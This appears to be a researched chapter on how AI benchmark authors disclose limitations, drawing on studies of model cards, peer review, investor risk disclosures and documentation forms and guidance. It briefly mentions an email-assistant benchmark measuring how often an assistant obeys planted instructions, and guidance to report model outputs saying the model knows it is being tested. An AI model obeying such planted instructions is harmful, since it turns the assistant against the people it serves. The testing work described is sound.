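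### Model cards left blank

Conferences can reject a paper that lacks a limitations section. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, offers a template for model cards but sets no standard for their content. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the site's model cards as of July 2024 and found 64,116 with a section on risks, limitations or similar subjects. About 85% of these sections had no substantive risk content. In 52,983 of those 54,448 sections, the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place.

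| Cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With substantive risk content | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With a risk section not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The same team summarizes these data differently in *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which reports that only 14% of model cards mention risks and that 96% of those copy their content from a small set of cards. Both papers use the July 2024 data, so neither confirms the other. The 14% includes all the blank templates, which do not really mention risks, and the 96% counts those templates as copies of one another. Blank sections are a larger problem than copying, though copying is still very common. Among the 9,668 cards with substantive content, at most 2,672 had their own text, so at least 72% were copies.

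About 13% of cards had substantive risk content in October 2022 (4,179 of 32,111), and that share fell by more than four-fifths in under two years. The number of cards grew fourteenfold over that time, and Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations whose developers reused the original card. Risk sections were more common for popular models in an earlier study the team cites, appearing for 39% of the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 17% of all cards.

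Some of the substantive disclosures are also too vague to use. Rao and colleagues quote warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which would be true of any model. Other developers were more helpful. One reported problems with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words), a limit users can check against their own texts.

### What authors leave out

Someone other than the authors has to look for a study's limitations to learn which ones the authors omitted. Reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, do this routinely when they assess each study's risk of bias. In *A Comparison of Self-Acknowledged Limitations With Risk-of-Bias Assessments From Systematic Reviews*, Menke, Lan and Kilicoglu compared the Cochrane reviewers' assessments of 803 articles with the limitations stated in those articles. The articles' authors had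 not acknowledged 38.1% of the limitations that reviewers rated as high risk.

These authors wrote about seven sentences on limitations per article, and only 53 articles had none. They most often discussed how they had measured outcomes, which came up in 69% of articles, but the most common high-risk problem the reviewers found was missing data. An article can therefore have a long limitations section that omits its most serious problem.

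The 38.1% is approximate, because software extracted and sorted the limitations and reviewers can misjudge a study. Menke and colleagues also report that authors failed to acknowledge 56.7% of all the reviewers' limitations, although the figures for high and unclear risk are both lower (38.1% and 53.0%). They do not explain the discrepancy, so their conclusion's wording, "more than a third", is safer than the exact number. For AI evaluations, the closest equivalent is the audit by Angulo and colleagues, in which 5% of documents fully reported their controls on direct contamination.

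### Why authors hold back

When Smith and colleagues designed REAL ML, they interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed four more. Over half of the 30 mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another included only three or four per paper, partly "to not admit to too many limitations for the reviewers".

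Some participants left out limitations because of what reviewers value or what other authors do. One said that because reviewers prefer general results, "you want to overemphasize your generalizability". Another knew of limitations that could have harmful effects on society but omitted them because other machine-learning papers don't mention such limitations. If many authors reason this way, their limitations sections will look alike and keep omitting the same limitations.

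Researchers also leave out limitations for reasons other than fear. Junior researchers had trouble recognizing limitations, partly because few published papers discussed any, and two had advisers who told them they listed too many. Participants also didn't know which limitations to prioritize when space was limited. One said colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity. Bounds like those for coverage gaps partly meet this need because they express different gaps in the same units as the score.

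One participant objected to speculative warnings in general, arguing that some health advice to pregnant women worried people for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. This is a good reason to separate measured problems from guesses, but not to hide what a benchmark did not test.

Smith and colleagues recruited most of the machine-learning researchers they interviewed through social media, and warn that people interested in limitations may have been more likely to volunteer. Researchers in the field as a whole could therefore be more reluctant to disclose limitations. The interviews also took place before ACL and EMNLP required a limitations section. Authors at those conferences can no longer leave the section out, but they still choose which limitations to disclose.

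### What peer review adds

Reviewers in medicine seem to ask for more discussion of limitations, at least in papers that they accept. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of randomized trials. The average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that started with none, 63 (31%) had at least one by publication. Eight manuscripts lost all of theirs, and a third of the published reports still had none.

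The fear of rejection may still be justified, because all 446 manuscripts eventually appeared in print and the comparison leaves out any that reviewers rejected for being too candid. Keserlioglu and colleagues suggest comparing accepted with rejected manuscripts, which would test directly whether candor leads to rejection. The size of the increase is also uncertain. After they adjusted for differences between journals and authors, it fell from 1.39 sentences to 0.62, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

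Authors used cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" in their discussion about as often after peer review as before. They added limitations but generally did not soften their claims, so a reader who skipped the new sentences would have come away with much the same impression.

### A limitations section that changed no minds

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested whether readers respond to limitations. They made two versions of 30 abstracts that favored a medical treatment, one with a limitations section of at most two sentences and one without. Each of 300 clinicians read one abstract and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it.

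The trial was large enough for this result to be informative. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 0.7-point drop in confidence to a 0.4-point rise, which excludes the one-point drop the researchers designed the trial to detect.

The trial, however, tested a short, standardized text. The limitations sections had a median of 27 words and began with "This review is limited by". In the published example, the first sentence lists the small samples and methodological quality of the included studies as limitations. The second adds that none was blinded or placebo-controlled and that two closed early. From these facts, the reader doesn't learn whether the treatment probably looks better than it is, or by how much. The abstract's conclusion came immediately afterwards and still favored the treatment in the same words as before.

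The readers were also experts. More than half had written a systematic review, and three-quarters had over ten years of clinical experience. They may have assumed that the evidence had the usual weaknesses, which would explain why their confidence was low even without the limitations section. The result is good evidence that a brief, neutral list of limitations adds little for such readers. It does not show how they would react to a specific statement such as "the true benefit is probably about half as large", or how less experienced readers would react to either one.

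### Specific warnings to investors

Research on companies' annual reports comes closer to testing specificity. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures it as the number of names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in the risk section, divided by the number of words. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than a sentence that mentions a segment and a supplier without naming them.

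Share prices moved more and trading volume was higher in the three days around the filing of reports with more specific risk sections. The researchers also looked at forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. A wide gap between the two should mean that the price is hard to predict. The gap reliably predicted later surprises only for companies with more specific disclosures, which suggests that the details helped analysts judge risk.

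Companies choose how specific to be, so something else about them might explain the price movements. To check, Hope and colleagues applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the rules required a risk section. They found no relationship in those years, which makes a lasting difference between companies a less likely explanation, but the evidence is still correlational. They also measured the size of price changes regardless of direction, so the result shows that investors reacted but not whether they reacted correctly. Useless detail can also raise a score that counts names and numbers. A benchmark paper could score well by giving the date of every exam it used without explaining why the dates matter.

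Experiments can isolate the effect of a disclosure's wording. Arikan (2022), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, showed 170 people a fictional travel company's warning about competition. One version mentioned "other online travel agencies", and the other named two rivals and added details such as a television campaign. The specific version made people less willing to invest, but only if they had first read a short article about competition in the industry. When the company later lost market share, readers of the generic version were more surprised and trusted the managers less.

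The generic warning, however, covered more threats than the specific one, since "other online travel agencies" includes the two named rivals and many more. Arikan attributes the stronger reaction to the specific warning to its vividness. Similarly, a benchmark paper that names one website with leaked questions might worry readers more than a paper that warns of leaks everywhere. An estimate of the leak's effect on the score would help readers judge how much it matters.

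Two further sets of experiments show that specific wording can make readers' judgments either more or less favorable. *Fruitless effort?* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of how a company manages its risks. Compared with no description, a generic one had almost no effect, while a specific one made people view the company more favorably. The specific description's greater length did not explain the difference. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found that specific detail about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, while specific detail about its consequences made them less willing.

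A benchmark author could use this to reassure readers by describing in detail how questions leaked while staying vague about the effect on the score. A good limitation statement therefore makes readers' estimates more accurate, and a drop in their confidence doesn't show that it has.

Standard warnings may even benefit the people who write them. According to Governance Intelligence's *Report raises concerns over legal disclaimers*, the accounting researchers Scott Asay and Jeffrey Hales found that inexperienced investors were more forgiving of a missed forecast if it had come with a legal disclaimer, even when managers had knowingly misled them.

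### Readers of AI evaluations

No published experiment appears to have varied the limitation statements in a benchmark paper and measured what readers concluded. The closest evidence is about model cards and AI tools.

In one test of RiskRAG, a system that drafts risk reports for AI models, Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a task. Participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously with RiskRAG's reports than with ordinary model cards, which shows that a better report can influence a choice. RiskRAG's reports linked risks to particular uses, ranked them by priority and suggested remedies, and the test didn't separate the effects of these improvements.

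Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied calibration, meaning how closely people's trust in an AI system matches its performance. The 418 UK participants used a system that classifies skin lesions, and received one of five introductions before judging 15 cases. One introduction warned, with an example, that small changes to a photograph, such as rotation or blurring, could greatly change the result. This disclosure was the only difference between introductions that reliably affected calibration on individual cases. But the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation, and participants did not become steadily better calibrated as they went along.

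Asking readers whether a warning influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring what they conclude. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, 52 people rated from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one.

An experiment on benchmark papers could use the email assistant as its example. One group would see only the 2% attack success rate, a second would also see the boilerplate caveat, and a third would see the rewritten statement instead. Everyone would estimate the success rate on new emails and decide whether the law firm should switch on the payment tool. Researchers could then compare the estimates with results on a fresh set of emails. Yavchitz and colleagues calculated that they needed 266 people to detect a one-point difference between two groups, so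 three groups of similar size would need about 400 people.

Before they publish, a benchmark's developers can run a smaller check of whether readers understand its limitations. The risk register for the AILuminate safety benchmark includes "User does not read disclaimers", and Ghosh and colleagues' remedy is to keep improving the display until users can state the limitations themselves. For a paper, the developers could ask a few colleagues from outside the project to read the abstract and main results, then write down what the score does not support. If these readers miss the main limitation, the developers should move or rewrite the passage that states it.

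## Forms, checklists and official guidance

Benchmark authors can use forms and checklists from researchers, and guidance from governments, to decide what to disclose. Some of these cover the benchmark itself, and others cover a single test of a single model. Some require no work from the authors.

### What each form covers

In 2024, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed BetterBench, a set of questions for judging a benchmark's quality. McGregor and colleagues say it covers how well the developers designed, implemented and documented the benchmark, and how well they will maintain it. BenchmarkCards is a standard format for describing a benchmark and its limitations separately from any model's results. For the medical exam, the card would record where the 500 questions came from, how the harness scores the answers and that none of the questions involves a conversation.

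Auto-BenchmarkCards is software that writes benchmark cards. According to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), it collects text from dataset catalogs, Hugging Face and published papers, uses a language model to arrange the text into a card, and then checks the card's facts for consistency.

STREAM is a reporting standard for what developers publish about chemical and biological evaluations of their own models. A STREAM report would therefore cover limitations specific to one test, such as who took part and how much help they had, which a general description of the benchmark can't include.

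Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, combine the automatic benchmark descriptions with a public database of test results. They flag missing settings and conflicting scores, and show who reported each result. A shorter summary has three fixed headings: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

BenchRisk, by McGregor and colleagues, lists ways a benchmark can mislead its users and scores how well the benchmark's authors have guarded against them.

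| Form | What it covers | Who completes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | Design, documentation and maintenance | Benchmark authors or outside assessors | During development or after release |
| BenchmarkCards | The benchmark, including its limitations | Benchmark authors | At release |
| Auto-BenchmarkCards | The same, as far as published sources go | Software | After publication |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests of one model | The model's developer | With the report on the model |
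| Evaluation Cards | Missing information, conflicting scores, a main caveat | Mostly software, with optional entries | As results appear |
| BenchRisk | 57 ways to mislead users | Outside assessors or benchmark authors | After release, with updates |

Timing affects which limitations a form can catch. Authors who work through BetterBench's questions while designing a benchmark can still fix the problems they find. Evaluation Cards come after publication, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out decisions that are seldom published, such as pilot runs and changes partway through a test. If the exam's developers had dropped 40 questions after a pilot because every model failed them, the card would show this only if their paper mentioned it. Reuel and colleagues leave such decisions to preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they start.

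### How BenchRisk scores a benchmark

McGregor and colleagues read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed each way they found that a benchmark could give users faulty information. They ended up with 57 of these failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are precautions that make a failure less likely or less serious.

The failure modes fall into five groups: comprehensiveness (coverage), correctness (bias), consistency (random variation in the score), intelligibility (whether users understand the result) and longevity (how long the benchmark stays useful).

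The risk from a failure mode is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts estimate the severity. The likelihood always starts at 1, so the assessors assume the worst until they learn of a precaution. If a failure mode has severity *s*, and a mitigation cuts the severity by a fraction *m*ₛ and the likelihood by a fraction *m*ₗ, the benchmark earns

*points* = *s* − *s*(1 − *m*ₛ)(1 − *m*ₗ)

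In one of the published examples, developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. The AILuminate safety benchmark restricts testing on demand, a mitigation that cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and leaves the severity unchanged. It therefore earns

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56

or about 0.6 points. WinoGrande, a public benchmark of commonsense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns nothing here. A second precaution would add less than the first. If it halved the remaining likelihood, from 0.3 to 0.15, AILuminate would earn another 0.12 points.

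McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each group and convert them to a scale on which a benchmark scores 100 if its developers have dealt with all known risk. Each benchmark's average across the five groups fell between 13 and 74, with AILuminate the highest, and all 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one group. McGregor and colleagues disclose that AILuminate is one of three benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk.

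Longevity scores were the worst, with 20 of the 26 benchmarks at 11 or below. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mostly to the benchmark authors' goals. Academic researchers want others to be able to repeat their work, and the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks strongly encourages them to publish their data. BetterBench also gives credit for accessible data, so a benchmark can't get full marks for both accessibility and longevity. A low longevity score is still a warning to a buyer, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's authors were careless.

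Comprehensiveness scores were low too. Sixteen benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task more broadly than their items could cover. McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark could score well here by limiting its stated scope to what its items test. For example, the medical exam's developers could stop calling it a test of "medical competence".

Five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, a social bias benchmark, to test whether different people would give the same scores. They all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations but split three to two on 46. Their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.53. The published scores may be more reliable, because two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed. Even so, a difference of a few points between benchmarks means little. The reviewers and one of BBQ's authors disagreed most about intelligibility, the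 group that includes whether users would understand the benchmark's limits.

BenchRisk's severities are expert judgments and have no fixed relation to a model's score. A law firm choosing an email assistant can't use a BenchRisk score of 60 to work out how often the assistant will obey a planted instruction. BenchRisk's list of failure modes is more useful to authors, who can treat each one they have taken no precaution against as a possible limitation. The severities roughly rank these limitations by importance, like the "Richter scale" that one researcher interviewed for REAL ML wanted. Authors still have to estimate how much each limitation could change their results.

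### What Evaluation Cards found in public records

Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, from 30 organizations. They measured how completely the records described each benchmark, using 28 fields that include its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median completeness was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields.

The 10.7% figure shows how little documentation a reader finds when looking up a benchmark in this database, not how little the original papers contain. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching automatic card, and the records for the other 424 lacked the descriptions that those cards supply. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card. A benchmark's record could be nearly empty even if its paper included two excellent pages on limitations.

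Reuel and colleagues also checked whether readers could repeat each test. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure they counted, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum response length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the records never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

An unreported setting can hide a limitation. *MCP-Atlas* could warn that its cap of 100 tool calls made some scores too low only because the cap was known. If a medical chatbot's answers are cut off at 200 words, they may end before they recommend a hospital visit. A reader who doesn't know about the limit might blame the model's medical knowledge.

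Developers left out more of the basic settings than independent evaluators did. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% on average. These pairs are unusual, since 98.2% of all pairs had a result from only one party.

Reuel and colleagues compared scores from different organizations on the same measure, and in 94 of 181 groups the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance, especially on small benchmarks. But without the settings, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from chance, the harness or something else.

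### What official texts ask for

In the United States, NIST took comments until March 31 on the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks. The voluntary guidance is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and NIST calls the practices in it preliminary. The draft has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it asked commenters when other methods would be more useful.

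NIST has since started on one of those other methods, the uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. The randomized trial of medical chatbots was one such study. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST invites comments on a draft about uplift until February 22, 2027.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of official AI evaluators, completed its first guide, *Best Practice*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as nine countries and the European Union. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It is also voluntary and still cites the initial draft of AI 800-2.

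Several of the guide's recommendations would give evaluators material for a limitation statement. The guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what the definition excludes and discuss the benchmark's weaknesses as a measure of it. They should consider the risk of contamination, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and describe known limitations in the documentation that accompanies the code. They should also report any model output stating that the model is being tested, and discuss how this might affect the result.

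The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed all of it when running the medical exam would still get no advice on whether a score of 90% justifies using the model in a clinic. The guide also excludes red-teaming and AI agents, so it doesn't help with describing the attacker in the email benchmark.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is right for the test itself, so errors in the medical exam's answer key would undermine it. External validity would fail if patients' questions were harder for the model than the exam's. Another team would need the harness and its settings to reproduce the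 result.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, is binding. The code's safety chapter is for companies that develop the most capable models. Those that sign it also agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model it covers, including their assessment of the model's risks. The code places no duties on a benchmark's authors, but a developer that relies on their benchmark will need to know its limits.

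Conferences have more power over authors. In 2025, NeurIPS required a completed checklist with every paper, including a question on whether the paper discusses its limitations. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, and NeurIPS told reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. That instruction addresses the fear of rejection that many researchers report. But authors can correctly answer "yes" even if their discussion is a single boilerplate caveat.

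### Whether forms lead to more boilerplate

Reuel and colleagues object to checklists because filling in forms by hand takes a lot of mental effort, repeats work that developers have already done for model cards, and leaves each team with records that others can't easily compare. They add that few people have adopted this kind of documentation in the past.

Completing these forms takes considerable work. A team that worked through BenchRisk's 196 mitigations and filled in the 28 fields of an Evaluation Card by hand would have to answer 224 questions before starting its own limitations section. Outside evaluators also have limited time and money, and the International Network's guide doesn't specify which of its recommendations they should prioritize. People who see a form as a chore may leave it unfinished. Most of the risk sections in Hugging Face model cards, for example, still contained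 the template's placeholder text.

Reuel and colleagues respond by making the fields optional. A partly completed card is still useful, and the system doesn't grade developers or rank them by completeness. Readers can see which fields are empty, so developers have some reason to fill them in. But a blank field is ambiguous, so for contamination and coverage it is better to require an answer and accept "unknown" with a reason, as the four-field contamination form does.

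Reuel and colleagues also rely on software to fill in most of the fields. This works well for facts that already exist in a usable form, such as the temperature or the harness version, which nobody should have to copy by hand. Limitations are harder because the software can only extract what somebody has written. If a paper contains only "contamination is possible", an accurate automatic card will repeat the caveat, and so will every website that uses the card. Checking the card against the paper won't show that anything is missing, since the two agree.

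A third remedy is to ask for numbers. Almost any team can answer "yes" to "Did you discuss contamination?" If the form instead asks how many items have appeared online with their answers, and how the team searched for them, the answer for the medical exam would have to be "100 of 500, by searching for the exact wording", which another team couldn't copy.

The most useful numbers are those readers can calculate with: the share of real use that no item tests, the separate scores on exposed and unexposed items, and the number of attempts per item. With these, the law firm could work out its own range for the email assistant even without a limitations section.

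A scored form gives authors a reason to take precautions, but also to claim more than they have done. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark authors' own BenchRisk scores to replace those of outside assessors, and they won't require evidence. They argue that authors know details outsiders can't see. This is true of some questions, such as who has had access to the private items. The argument is less convincing for intelligibility. Authors are poorly placed to judge whether a stranger would understand their documentation, so outside assessors should keep scoring that part.

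### Who updates a statement, and when to retire a benchmark

A limitation statement can become false after publication. For example, "None of our questions is online" becomes false when somebody posts one. A reader who found only OpenAI's 2024 launch post for SWE-bench Verified would have missed the much more specific evidence of leaks that OpenAI published in 2026.

The party that can observe a change should report it, as with the original disclosures about contamination. Benchmark authors should announce leaks, errors in the answer key and changes in who has access. McGregor and colleagues give the example of authors who share their data with a paying partner, which could invalidate a precaution they had claimed. Evaluators should correct their reports if they find, for instance, that the model had internet access, and developers should say if a later round of training included the benchmark's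 items.

Outsiders often notice problems first, so they need somewhere to report them. BenchRisk has a public repository with forms for proposing new failure modes and corrections, and benchmark authors could provide something similar for their items. Since they can't change copies of the paper already downloaded, they can post a dated notice of any problems on the benchmark's page. Leaderboards should link to the notice, because many readers never open the paper.

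Version numbers help readers match a score to the right statement. The International Network recommends numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first digit changes for significant design changes, the second for smaller additions or adjustments, and the third for error fixes. Even an error fix can affect a close comparison. Correcting the answers to five of the 500 medical questions could change a model's score by one percentage point. Authors should therefore state the largest effect each new version could have on scores and rerun some of the older models.

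Whether to retire a benchmark depends on what people use it for. The International Network warns evaluators about saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score too close together for the results to distinguish them. Errors in the answer key can cause saturation below 100%. Suppose 15 of the medical exam's 500 official answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 97%, and could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. Once the best models reach about 97%, the authors should advise against using the exam to choose between them. A hospital could still use it to check that an update hasn't made its chatbot much worse.

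Authors can plan for this by stating at the start when the benchmark should be retired. For the medical exam, they might write, "Do not use this exam to rank models once several score above 95%, or once more than half of the questions are online." Anyone can then check whether these conditions are met, even if the authors have moved on to other work.

Evaluation Cards have an optional field for whether a benchmark is maintained, out of use or superseded. People must fill it in by hand, and nobody had done so for any of the 635 benchmarks when Reuel and colleagues surveyed them. The field was new, so this doesn't show that benchmark authors refused. Until authors use it, the websites that host benchmarks could ask them once a year whether their entries are still correct, and mark a benchmark as unmaintained if nobody replies.
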